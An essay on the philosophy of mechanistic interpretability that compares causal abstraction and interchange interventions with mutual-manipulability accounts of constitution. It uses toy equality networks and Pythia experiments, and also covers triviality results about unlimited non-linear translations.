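Inert neurons can mislead us more once we allow translations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A direction halfway between the two varies with gender, and moving the model's state along it can change "is" to "are", even though gender normally has no effect on the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such combined directions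 in trained models on two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

Conversely, a mapping can leave out relevant neurons. K₁ passes all four conditions of MIE but is a forgotten variable in the equality mapping, so a neuron's absence from a mapping is no evidence that it is irrelevant.

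Other algorithms do have a variable whose cell can include K₁. If an algorithm's only variable is the final answer and its cell is the whole second hidden layer, which includes K₁, the mapping is exact. K₁ can also be a cell by itself. For example, an algorithm could check separately whether only the first pair differs and whether only the second pair differs, and answer "yes" if neither is true. With K₁ as the cell for the first check, the network and the algorithm agree on 240 of 256 swaps, an IIA of 94%, while an idle cell would score 69%. The 16 failures occur when we put K₁ = 1 into a run where both pairs differ.

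So whether K₁ is in a cell depends on the algorithm we are testing, but its effect on the answer does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* presents causal abstraction as a way to relate descriptions that serve different explanatory goals. This is a sensible way to read a mapping, and it means we should not treat one mapping as an inventory of a network's parts.

### Backup copies

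Testing each unit in a cell separately would identify the spare unit, but it can also wrongly reject units that matter. Suppose a network makes three copies of the comparison of the first pair. Each copy is 1 if the pair differs and 0 if it matches, and the next layer uses the majority value. This is easy to compute with ReLU units as ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), where t is the sum of the copies. The result is 1 when at least two copies are 1, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network works as before.

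| Units swapped together | Can the swap change the answer? | IIA for B₁ |
|---|---|---|
| one copy | no | 50% |
| one copy and an inert unit | no | 50% |
| any two copies | yes | 100% |
| all three copies | yes | 100% |
| two copies and an inert unit | yes | 100% |

When tested alone, each copy fails both the inhibition and the excitation experiment, though its activity varies with the input. An inert unit that records the same comparison gives exactly the same results, so no set of experiments on single units can distinguish it from a backup copy.

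Swapping several copies together shows that they matter. Mutual manipulability permits this, because X can be a group of units, but the criterion gives no guidance on which groups to try. Tests of causal abstraction normally involve groups, and the hypothesis that something in the network encodes B₁ gives a reason to keep looking after one copy fails the test.

The mapping requirement still can't identify the right group, even if we try to remove bystanders by asking for the smallest cell that scores 100%. That cell would exclude the inert unit, but it would also exclude one of the three copies, since any two are enough. The choice of copy is arbitrary, and the excluded one becomes a forgotten variable even though it does exactly the same work as the other two.

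### A sterile effect that becomes a variable

In the cases so far, the cell contained something that affected the answer. A translation can remove even this connection between the two standards, as it does in the odd circuit from the previous section, which Geiger and colleagues call M*. In M*, D₁ is same(A₁, A₂), and D₂ computes the whole answer, same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄)), which C copies. D₁ is therefore a sterile effect. Without a translation, D₁ scores 50% as the cell for B₁, like any idle cell.

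The translation defines B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = same(D₁, D₂). To set B₁ to a value b, we follow the general recipe for interventions under a translation:

1. Compute D₁ and D₂ as usual.
2. Translate them. B₁ is same(A₁, A₂). B₂ is same(D₁, D₂), which works out as same(A₃, A₄), because comparing with D₁ twice cancels out.
3. Replace B₁ with b and leave B₂ alone.
4. Translate back. D₁ is now b, and D₂ is same(b, B₂), or same(b, same(A₃, A₄)).

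This gives the following operations on the original circuit:

| Intervention in the new description | D₁ becomes | D₂ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| set B₁ to 1 | 1 | 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, otherwise 0 |
| set B₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 if A₃ and A₄ match, otherwise 1 |

(The paper gives D₁ the value 1 in the operation that sets B₁ to 0. This is apparently a slip, since B₁ and D₁ are equal by definition.)

On the input (1,0,0,0), M* has D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0, and its answer is "no". If we set only D₁ to 1, the answer stays "no", but if we set B₁ to 1, D₂ changes as well and the answer becomes "yes", as in the equality circuit. M* matches the equality circuit for every input and every intervention on B₁ and B₂, so it implements that circuit under this translation.

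By Woodward's standards, the operation on B₁ is not an ideal intervention on D₁, because it changes the answer by a route that bypasses D₁. A defender of the translation can correctly reply that it was an intervention only on B₁. The entailment proved above holds for B₁, which varies with the input and affects the output, but it doesn't carry over to D₁, even though B₁ and D₁ have the same value in every run.

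Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people will feel M* doesn't really carry out the equality algorithm. They trace this feeling to ideas about good explanation, particularly the idea that an explanation should predict how a system will handle new cases. Their example is a child who does the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the equality algorithm and can tell "up" from "down", the child should also manage the task with shapes and arrows, since only the input to one comparison has changed.

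This suggests a test that distinguishes the two circuits. Suppose we extend the gate that compares the first pair so that it can handle a new kind of object. In the equality circuit, the rest of the algorithm uses the new result, so the whole task now works for these objects. In M*, extending the gate for D₁ achieves nothing, because D₂ makes its own comparison. We could have anticipated this failure from mutual manipulability, but not from the perfect IIA.

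### Matching and interchange

MIE and causal abstraction both restrict the values a researcher may write into a part. MIE imposes a matching condition, and causal abstraction's interchange interventions use only values that the network itself produces.

Both rules exclude H₁ = 200, but they differ on smaller values. The table shows the network's answers when the first pair matches and a researcher sets H₁ to different values.

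| Value written into H₁ | Answer if the second pair matches | Answer if the second pair differs | The network treats the first pair as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | matching |
| 0.001 | no | no | neither consistently |
| 0.5 | no | yes | different |
| 1 | no | yes | different |
| 50 | no | yes | different |
| 200 | no | no | neither consistently |

If a range means everything between the lowest and highest recorded values, matching permits setting H₁ to 0.001. On the input (0,0,0,0), this changes the answer to "no", so H₁ would pass the excitation test with a value that has no consistent meaning in the network. Interchange interventions exclude 0.001 because H₁ is only ever 0 or 1. They also exclude 0.5 and 50, although the network handles both well. Interchange is therefore the safer rule, and it is precise where Craver and colleagues admit theirs is vague, but it can't show how far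 the network's behaviour extends beyond the values it normally uses.

In another respect, matching is the stricter rule, because it ties the bottom-up experiments to recordings made while the behaviour in question occurs. An interchange intervention can take its value from any input in the test set. A researcher studying how a language model answers English questions might therefore insert a value that the model produced on a French text but may never produce when answering those questions. Restricting the source inputs to the behaviour under study would combine the advantages of both rules.

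Neither rule prevents unnatural combinations of natural values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this with two units whose normal states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 41% farther from the centre than any normal state. Combining coordinates this way can also produce a state outside almost any other shape, but not outside a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

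This explains why the correct mapping of the equality network is well behaved. The sums H₁ + H₂ and H₃ + H₄ can each be 0 or 1 independently, so swapping one of them always gives a combination that some input also produces. Inputs can only give (K₁, K₃) the values (0,0), (0,1) or (1,1), but swapping one of them can produce (1,0).

An unnatural state is harmless if it differs from normal states only in ways that don't affect later layers. It is a serious problem if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, especially when that pathway happens to give the predicted answer, because the result would then support the hypothesis under both standards.

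### In which senses abstraction is stronger

The usual view is right for claims about a whole cell. If the mapping is exact and the variable matters on values that ordinary inputs produce, the cell must pass the test of mutual manipulability. But a cell can pass that test even when the proposed mapping fails, as the hypothesis about the first object shows. A claim of exact mapping is also easier to refute. Three experiments were enough to show that H₁ is relevant to one behaviour, whereas the equality circuit gives predictions for 256 interventions, and a single wrong prediction would refute an exact match.

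For a claim about single neurons, neither standard implies the other. K₁ passes MIE but has no place in the equality circuit, and the spare unit can have a place in the circuit's mapping without passing MIE. When translations are used, the two standards can disagree even about something that has the same value as a variable in the algorithm, as they do about D₁.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls causal abstraction a necessary condition for a valid interpretation and says that it needs other theories to complement it. That is reasonable if an interpretation is a claim about which algorithm a network carries out, but the same condition should not be used to decide which components the network needs. An engineer who kept only the neurons in the cells of the equality mapping might keep the useless spare unit, but would delete the whole second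 hidden layer and cut the output off from the input.

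## Constitution or implementation

An interchange test on H₁ and H₂ shows that the two units together play the role of B₁. A researcher might conclude that the network "contains" a comparison of the first pair. This could mean that the network carries out an algorithm with this step, which is a claim about implementation, or that the comparison is a component of the network's behaviour, which is a claim about constitution. The test is much better evidence for the claim about implementation than for the one about constitution.

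### Levels of mechanism and levels of abstraction

Both claims place the hidden units at a lower level than something else, but the word "level" has several meanings. In *Levels* (2015), Craver distinguishes these meanings by the kinds of things at different levels, the relation between those things, and the rule that assigns each thing to its level.

Levels in a mechanism relate a whole to its working parts. A neuron's firing is one level below the worm's response to touch, and the opening of its ion channels is one level below the firing. Craver and colleagues stress that such levels are local to a mechanism. An ion channel in a worm and a bicycle chain are neither at the same level nor at different levels, because they don't belong to the same mechanism.

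Levels of abstraction are different descriptions of one system. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what hardware runs it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a choice of which features of a system to observe. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, treat Marr's levels as three perspectives that we need to understand a mechanism. The blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* objects that Marr's scheme has too few levels, since a brain consists of systems, which consist of areas, and so on. A brain does have many layers of parts, but this is an objection to Marr only if his levels were meant to be layers of parts.

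| | Levels of mechanism | Levels of abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What is at different levels | the activity of a whole and the activities of its parts | two descriptions of the same system |
| Relation | the lower activity is part of the higher one | the lower description determines the higher one |
| Rule | a component is one level below its mechanism | a description is higher if it leaves out detail |
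| Example | H₁'s activity and the network's judgement | the values of H₁ and H₂, and the value of B₁ |

The equality network shows that implementation and constitution can each occur without the other. The cell for C is a single unit, Y, and C is 1 if Y is zero or less and 0 if Y is positive. C describes the same output as Y more coarsely, and neither is a part of the other. K₁ is a working part of the network, but no variable in the circuit corresponds to it.

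B₁ is easier to misread because its cell has two units, which makes it look like a whole with two parts. B₁ is a coarse description of the two units' joint state, not the pair of units that H₁ belongs to. The values of H₁ and H₂ determine the value of B₁ without any further step in the network. In *Parts and wholes*, Craver contrasts this kind of relation with the one between a whole and a single part. A grain of sand contributes to the mass of a pile but doesn't determine it. Similarly, H₁ is 1 on both (1,0,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), but the network outputs "no" for one and "yes" for the other.

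We could still describe the comparison of the first pair as a small mechanism, in which H₁ detects one kind of difference and H₂ the opposite, but this makes a further claim about how the units divide the comparison. The match with the circuit would be just as exact if a single unit held the absolute difference between X₁ and X₂.

### Paired interventions

According to the fat-handedness objection, nobody can intervene surgically on a whole, because whatever changes the whole also changes its parts by another route. The same problem arises if we put B₁, H₁ and H₂ into one causal model. We can't set B₁ to 0 while holding the units at (0,0), because B₁ is 1 whenever they are at (0,0). Craver and colleagues point out that no experiment can separate a whole from all of its parts. In ordinary fat-handedness, a better experiment can separate the two effects, such as the comfort of taking a pill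 and the effect of the drug in it.

Causal abstraction avoids the problem by using two models. B₁ is a variable only in the circuit, and the hidden units H₁ and H₂ are variables only in the network. A researcher sets B₁ to 0 in the circuit, sets the units to (1,0) in the network, and compares the outputs. Each intervention is surgical in its own model. The map ω pairs the two interventions by translation, not through a causal path, so the researcher never has to intervene on a whole while holding its parts fixed.

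Woodward's later definition of an intervention achieves something similar within one model, by allowing an intervention on X to change whatever X supervenes on. Krickel raised a problem with this definition in the comments on a blog post by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. To use this exception, researchers must already know which variables X supervenes on, so they can't use the definition alone to find out what a phenomenon is made of. A researcher who uses causal abstraction also has to choose a mapping in advance, but the mapping is a hypothesis that can fail, as it did when we used K₃ for B₁.

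This solves the problem of how to intervene on a high-level variable, but it doesn't answer the question about constitution. Craver's top-down experiments were meant to help show that a part belongs to a whole. In an interchange test, the hypothesis already specifies how B₁ relates to its two units, and the experiment tests whether those units affect the network's answer in the way B₁ affects the circuit's. A researcher needs to know this to identify the algorithm, but it doesn't establish whether the units are parts of B₁.

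### An argument from causal betweenness

A defender of causal abstraction could reply that a passed test settles constitution after all:

1. Being constitutively relevant to a process is the same as lying causally between its input and its output.
2. A cell that passes an interchange test lies causally between the network's input and its output.
3. Therefore, a cell that passes an interchange test is constitutively relevant to what the network does.

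The claim about interchange tests is too general, because the path through a cell can be blocked even when the match is exact, and a cell can contain inert units. But H₁ and H₂ lie between input and output, because they carry the whole effect of the first pair on the answer. For this cell, the argument depends on whether constitutive relevance is causal betweenness.

Baumgartner and Casini find three possible meanings of "causally between" and object to each. The simplest is that a part lies on some causal path from input to output. Matched interlevel experiments (MIE) would establish this, but the recording experiment together with either of the other two experiments would also establish it, so the matching condition would have no purpose.

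A stricter meaning is that influence can pass along the whole path. Baumgartner and Casini borrow an example in which a drug lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair to grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it never makes hair grow, even though there is a path from the drug to hair growth. MIE doesn't rule out such cases, but a standard test does, at least under ideal conditions. In that test, the experimenter keeps the background fixed, blocks every other path, and checks whether changing the input still changes the output.

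This test also settles the case of K₃, which MIE left open. If we switch X₁ to 1 on the input (0,0,1,0) but hold K₁, K₂ and K₄ at their old values, the answer still changes to "yes", so the first pair can affect the answer through K₃. Baumgartner and Casini make the same point about the two kidneys.

The third meaning is broad enough to include the bicycle's bottom bracket. Baumgartner and Casini compare the bracket to oxygen, which a burning match needs to start a forest fire but does not produce.

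H₁ and H₂ count as constituents in either of the first two senses, though this makes constitution a kind of causation, as Baumgartner and Casini object. They also argue that MIE no longer involves intervening on the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the way a worm's movement depends on touch, tapping the worm doesn't change it, but rewiring the worm's brain would. Similarly, changing X₁ may change the network's answer, but the rule that connects its inputs to its answers changes only if the weights do.

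### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory turns the fat-handedness problem into a definition. Let Ψ be the phenomenon and Φ₁ the activity of a candidate part. Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V, containing Ψ and a group of other variables to which Φ₁ belongs, that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: whenever the activities in the group occur, they are together a part, in space and time, of an occurrence of Ψ.
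- Coupling: anything in V that causes Ψ also causes some member of the group.
- Minimality: without any one of its members, the group would no longer satisfy Coupling.
- No De-Coupling: Coupling continues to hold however researchers expand V.

Researchers can never finish checking the last condition, so support for it is inductive. They keep adding causes of Ψ and see whether any changes only Ψ. Unlike MIE, the theory gives necessary as well as sufficient conditions, so it can also show that something is not a constituent. Under the theory, both kidneys are constituents because each belongs to some minimal group, but the bicycle's bracket is not, because the bracket and the movement have no common cause. Şerban and Holm argued in 2020 that this approach describes research on memory better than mutual manipulability does.

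Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, objects to the idea that a cause reaches a whole and its part by separate paths. When someone pushes a cart full of groceries, the groceries move too, but there is only one push. Krickel replies that interventionists tell paths apart by the variables on them, and the loaded cart and the groceries are different variables. This seems right about causal models, but it also means that the number of paths depends partly on how a researcher describes the cart.

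Choices of description cause more trouble when we apply the theory to the equality network. Let Ψ be the value of B₁. B₁ cannot change unless H₁ or H₂ changes, and neither unit is enough by itself. Changing the first pair from (0,0) to (0,1) changes B₁ but not H₁, and changing it to (1,0) changes B₁ but not H₂. Together, H₁ and H₂ therefore satisfy all the conditions except perhaps Parthood. But we defined B₁ as a function of these two units, so no experiment could have broken the coupling. We could just as well define a variable that is 1 when K₃ is 0 and 0 when K₃ is 1. No experiment could break its coupling with K₃ either, even though K₃ fails as the cell for B₁.

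Parthood is the only condition that could separate constitution from abstraction here, and the theory makes it easy to meet. One thing is part of another if the region of space and time it occupies lies inside the other's region. If an occurrence of B₁ is located where its two units are, each unit counts as part of that occurrence.

If Ψ is the network's answer instead, the theory excludes too much. A programmer can change the answer by overwriting Y without changing any hidden unit, so only Y remains coupled to it. We could avoid this by letting Ψ stand for the whole process from input to answer, but a process is hard to capture in one variable. Kistler (2025) notes in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that Krickel has raised this objection to such accounts in general.

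Kistler raises similar objections to a later account by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel. Their account uses interventions that directly change at most one activity at each lower level and that change the part and the whole at the same time. Living mechanisms rarely allow such interventions, because several neurons respond to a touch in parallel and each neuron has many channels. In an artificial network, programmers can easily overwrite one unit, but the network's answer changes only later in the forward pass.

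### If only mediation remains

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees with Baumgartner and Casini that MIE reduces constitution to causation, but doesn't try to restore the difference. This leaves only causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Şerban examines experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a neuron, and argues that experiments of the kind MIE requires establish mediation without needing the notion of constitution. Once constitution is just betweenness, appeals to levels or to a special kind of explanation don't help. On this view, mechanistic research is valuable because it has good methods for studying causes at several scales.

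If Şerban is right, the argument from betweenness works for H₁ and H₂, but it shows only that the first pair affects the answer through them. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to control the network.

Kistler thinks we lose too much if we treat a mechanism as nothing but the causal chain between its input and its output. We can then replace the worm's response with a chain of neural activities, and each neural activity with a chain of molecular ones, until we have a single chain of fundamental events and all the higher levels are just labels for stretches of it. Kistler calls this "mechanistic nihilism". He objects that there may be no fundamental level, and that causation may have no place in fundamental physics. Scientists also manipulate both whole worms and their smallest parts, which is a good reason to think that both are real.

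He proposes building a model in two steps. Researchers first find the causes and effects of each candidate part, using techniques suited to its level. For example, they touch the worm's head with an instrument about the size of the head and record from a neuron with an electrode. Then they combine the results into one model and add constitution relations based on where and when each activity occurs.

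B₁ is more than a label in Kistler's sense, because the hypothesis that K₃ plays the role of B₁ failed a test, which a mere label can't do. Causal abstraction can therefore show that a high-level variable describes something real about a network. But Kistler's second step, which relies on place and time, does little to narrow down the candidate parts of the network, because every hidden unit, even an inert one, lies inside the network and gets its value between input and output.

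In *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, Aizawa questions whether experiments that cross levels are enough to describe how scientists confirm such claims. MIE has no role for experiments within a single level. In one such experiment, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley controlled the voltage across a nerve fibre and measured the current. They inferred that sodium ions were flowing into the fibre because this would explain the current, though they hadn't measured the ions. Aizawa calls such reasoning abductive, meaning that a hypothesis gains support from what it explains and can be defeated by a better rival.

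The same reasoning applies to experiments that cross levels. One of Aizawa's examples is flutter, the sensation produced by rapid vibration on the skin. Researchers found neurons in a monkey's cortex that fired in time with the vibration. Others stimulated clusters of such neurons directly, and the monkeys pressed a button to show which of two stimuli had the higher frequency. The hypothesis that the firing makes up the sensation explains both results. Aizawa claims only that scientists also use evidence that MIE leaves out, not that MIE is mistaken.

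This suggests a modest way to use interchange tests as evidence of constitution. The hypothesis that H₁ and H₂ each detect one kind of difference in the first pair explains why swapping both gives the results the circuit predicts and why zeroing either one causes errors on exactly four inputs. The hypothesis is about parts and how they are organised, and the two kinds of experiment together support it better than a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone.

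### Implementation as a relation between causal models

Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as an account of implementation, not as a claim that a cell is a part. Philosophers had already asked what makes it true that a physical system implements a computation. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that the system's states must map onto the states of a computational model so that the transitions match. This condition proved too easy to satisfy, as the next section explains. In the 1990s, David Chalmers added that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations to one another mirror the structure of the model.

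Geiger and colleagues make this idea of mirroring precise by defining implementation as abstraction-under-translation, a relation between two causal models. Claiming that a brain implements an algorithm therefore first requires a causal model of the brain. For a neural network, the weights and functions already provide one. This gives interpretability researchers a large advantage over neuroscientists, but it doesn't change what a successful match means.

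Some philosophers would add a requirement about meaning, following Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues say this could be done by limiting the translations to operations on parts of the system that represent something. They prefer the weaker definition, without this limit, and use predictions in new cases to judge which implementations also make good explanations. They cite research in which finding a language model's causal variables helped predict its answers to altered questions, such as when a task about prices used Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

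Their account assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they acknowledge that Piccinini denies this. On his mechanistic view, a system with the right causal structure computes only if it is also a mechanism with the function of computing. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* likewise rejects the idea that everything is computational, since many mechanisms do not compute.

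Suppose water running through cracks in a hillside happened to match the equality circuit under every intervention. The hillside would implement the circuit by Geiger and colleagues' definition, but it would not compute anything on Piccinini's view, because comparing pairs is not its function. The disagreement matters less for trained networks, since people train them to perform tasks. It could still matter for a network's intermediate steps, because training usually rewards correct answers rather than a particular way of reaching them.

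### The mechanists' own mapping requirement

Mechanists also had a mapping requirement, and they had it before interpretability researchers began to use causal abstraction. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argued that a model which merely reproduces a phenomenon does not explain it. They called their condition model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M, and it has two parts:

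- The model's variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism.
- The dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations among those components.

The equality circuit meets both conditions. B₁ corresponds to H₁ and H₂, and the dependence of C on B₁ corresponds to their effect on Y. The forgotten variables don't violate 3M, because it requires a counterpart for each variable in the model, not for each component of the mechanism. Causal abstraction adds a detailed way to test whether the dependencies correspond.

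3M is stricter about what can serve as a counterpart. The odd circuit M* implements the equality circuit under a translation. But D₁, the only component of M* that could plausibly correspond to B₁, has no effect on the answer, so the equality circuit fails 3M as a model of M*.

Not everyone thinks a good model needs such a mapping. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) uses work in computational neuroscience to argue that computational explanation is distinct from mechanistic explanation. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, classes one mathematical model as a minimal model explanation. Such explanations show why systems with different details behave alike, so mapping the model onto one system's parts would not serve their purpose. Cao (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, keeps the requirement but argues that some neural networks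 satisfy it as models of the brain, given the right notion of mapping.

### When lower-level detail becomes irrelevant

These critics need a way to tell which details an explanation can safely omit. Woodward's answer is conditional irrelevance. Suppose we hold the high-level variables at certain values and vary the lower-level details in any way compatible with those values. If the outcome never changes, the details are conditionally irrelevant to it. They may still matter when we don't hold the high-level variables fixed.

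The examples from earlier sections give different results:

| What we hold fixed | What we change | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| B₁ = 0 | H₁ and H₂, from (1,0) to (0,1) | never |
| B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1 | K₁, from 1 to 0 | yes, from "no" to "yes" |
| total cholesterol of 200 | LDL, from 100 to 150 | yes, the risk rises |

The first row shows why merging (1,0) and (0,1) does not make the circuit a worse explanation of the answer. In the cholesterol example, the total leaves out something that the risk depends on.

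K₁ is different because it remains relevant even when B₁ and B₂ stay the same. Leaving K₁ out of the circuit means treating the route from B₁ and B₂ to C as a single step, and explaining how the network carries out that step requires putting K₁ back.

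## Triviality when any mapping is allowed

Under Putnam's early condition, an object implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. This condition is far too easy to meet. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam himself argued that almost any object meets it for almost any computation. Causal abstraction requires much more than matching states, but it is also too easy to satisfy if researchers may use any mapping they like.

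### Rocks, walls and automata

Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states according to rules. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's physical state changes slightly from one minute to the next, so we can list its states over four minutes as r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. With other definitions, it would match a different automaton. John Searle made the same point in 1992 when he said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

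David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. Our definitions of A and B describe only what the rock happened to do. Chalmers found that this requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs, since any object containing a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also required that the computation's state be a list of values, that each value have its own part of the system, and that the parts affect one another as the rules specify. To implement the equality circuit, a rock would need one part for B₁ and another for B₂, and both would have to affect a third part in the way that B₁ and B₂ affect C.

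Constructive abstraction makes these demands exact, but researchers who study trained networks also allow translations, and a translation changes what counts as a part.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if translations have no limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
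- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would clearly produce it.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers all interchange interventions, including those with several sources and those that take values from runs that were already patched. We therefore know before testing such a network that some translation gives the algorithm an IIA of 100%.

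The second condition is the hardest to meet, because ReLU can erase information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, meet it with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding.

The equality network doesn't meet this condition. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both set the whole first hidden layer to zero, so under any translation of the hidden layers, swapping in values from one has the same effect as swapping in values from the other. An algorithm that stores the value of the first object predicts different answers for these two swaps when the base is (0,0,0,0), so no translation can make it fit. The theorem therefore allows some algorithms to be ruled out, but only if the network discards information about its input.

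### A translation that carries out the algorithm

We can follow the construction on a network for the equality task that does keep all the information. Suppose its last hidden layer has two units. Z₁ is 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Z₂ is the four inputs read as a binary number from 0 to 15, so it is 12 for (1,1,0,0). The output depends only on the sign of Z₁.

By this layer the network has already worked out its answer. We can still "show" that the layer stores V, the value of the first object, for later comparison with the second:

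1. Translate the state that each input produces into a pair of identical codes. Input 12 becomes (12,12), and input 0 becomes (0,0). The first code is the cell for V, and the second belongs to no cell.
2. Swap the cell from input 12 into a run on input 0. This gives (12,0), a pair that no input produces, so we may still choose which state of the layer it stands for.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer. V is 1 on the source, while the second object is 0 on the base and the second pair matches, so the answer is "no".
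4. Let (12,0) stand for a state with Z₁ = −1 and an unused serial number, such as 292. The network then outputs "no".
5. Do the same for the other 239 pairs of different inputs.

The translation is reversible because no two pairs stand for the same state. Every swap gives the predicted answer. We could fill in the table differently and get the same perfect score for B₁, or for an algorithm that takes absurd, unnecessary steps.

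The general proof builds such a translation layer by layer. When infinitely many inputs are possible, it relies on there being more states than swaps. If a state clearly produces some answer, all the states close to it produce that answer too. There are uncountably many of these nearby states but only countably many swaps, so an unused state is always available.

The table we use as the mapping carries out the algorithm's steps. The network only has to encode which input it received and be able to produce each answer, and almost any network that solves the task can do both.

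### What learned maps achieved

An existence proof doesn't show whether researchers would find such a translation. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with three classes of maps. One left the neurons unchanged, one used linear maps (rotations and reflections), and one used reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space in complicated but reversible ways.

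For the equality task, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which answered over 99% of inputs correctly. With linear maps, they found the two comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, as in the earlier experiments with rotations. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. So the inference that the network has already combined its comparisons by the third layer depends on which maps we allow.

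They also tested the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

| Network | Hypothesised variable | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the equality task | both comparisons, or only the first | close to 100% |
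| Trained on the equality task | value of the first object | about 50% |
| Untrained, equality task | both comparisons | over 80% |
| Pythia models before training | order of the names | about 100% |
| Pythia, tested on names absent from the search | order of the names | low |

The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the Pythia task. The largest model began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage, even before training began.

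A network can fail a task and still match an algorithm that solves it, even though the theorem assumes the network succeeds. In the two-unit layer, for example, if Z₁ had the wrong sign on every input, the 16 tests in which base and source are the same would fail. The other 240 would still succeed because their answers come from the table, so the IIA would be 94%.

The search easily found maps for all but one of the hypotheses in the table, even on networks with random weights. The exception was the value of the first object. Geiger and colleagues say that the maps proved "strikingly difficult" to find and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only of that hypothesis.

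When Sutter and colleagues searched for a map using 1.28 million training examples, IIA for the first object stayed at or below 55% even on those examples. With only 1,000 examples it exceeded 99% on the examples themselves, so the map could memorise a small set but not a large one. The trained network had not erased the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs shared a hidden state. But it had pushed together the inputs that it treats alike. The closest inputs that differed in at least one comparison were about twice as far apart as the closest inputs that agreed on both, and this ratio rose to about 19 in the first hidden layer and about 45 in the third. The theorem applies if the hidden states keep any trace of the first object, but a learned map must also be able to detect that trace.

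The successful maps are harder to dismiss as memorisation because they were scored on examples that the search had not used. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalise. A likely reason is that a flexible map can learn to do part of the task itself if the network passes on enough information about its input.

### Allowing only linear maps

Banning non-linear maps solves the problem in the two-unit layer. Z₁ is 1 on both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,1,1). The algorithm that stores the first object predicts "no" for a swap between these inputs in either direction, so each swap has to bring Z₁ below zero. Under a linear map, the change a swap makes depends linearly on the difference between source and base, so reversing the swap reverses the change. If one swap lowers Z₁, the other must raise it, so no linear map can pass both tests.

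The Pythia results also support this remedy. While the largest model was learning the task, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with its accuracy, as we would expect if they measured something about the model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may be learning some of the task too.

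A more basic objection is that allowing only linear maps assumes an answer to how networks store information, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Under this rule, the small recurrent networks with onion representations would not count as storing their tokens separately, although researchers can change one token at a time. Sutter and colleagues later showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can still fit spurious variables, so the rule is also too lenient in places.

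We could instead weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can also learn a task from raw information. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on a standard. This leaves what the 2025 paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss real structure, but the test is meaningless without a limit on the map's complexity.

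### Natural parts and independent meanings

Another response is to require natural vehicles. The state "Z₁ is −1 and the serial number is 292" looks as contrived as "r₁ or r₃". Geiger and colleagues consider banning such gerrymandered states, an idea they connect with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. But it is hard to say what makes a state natural. If "natural" means "simple to describe in terms of neurons", then an onion representation is less natural than many useless directions. If it means "the way this network really works", we need to know how the network works before we can apply the test.

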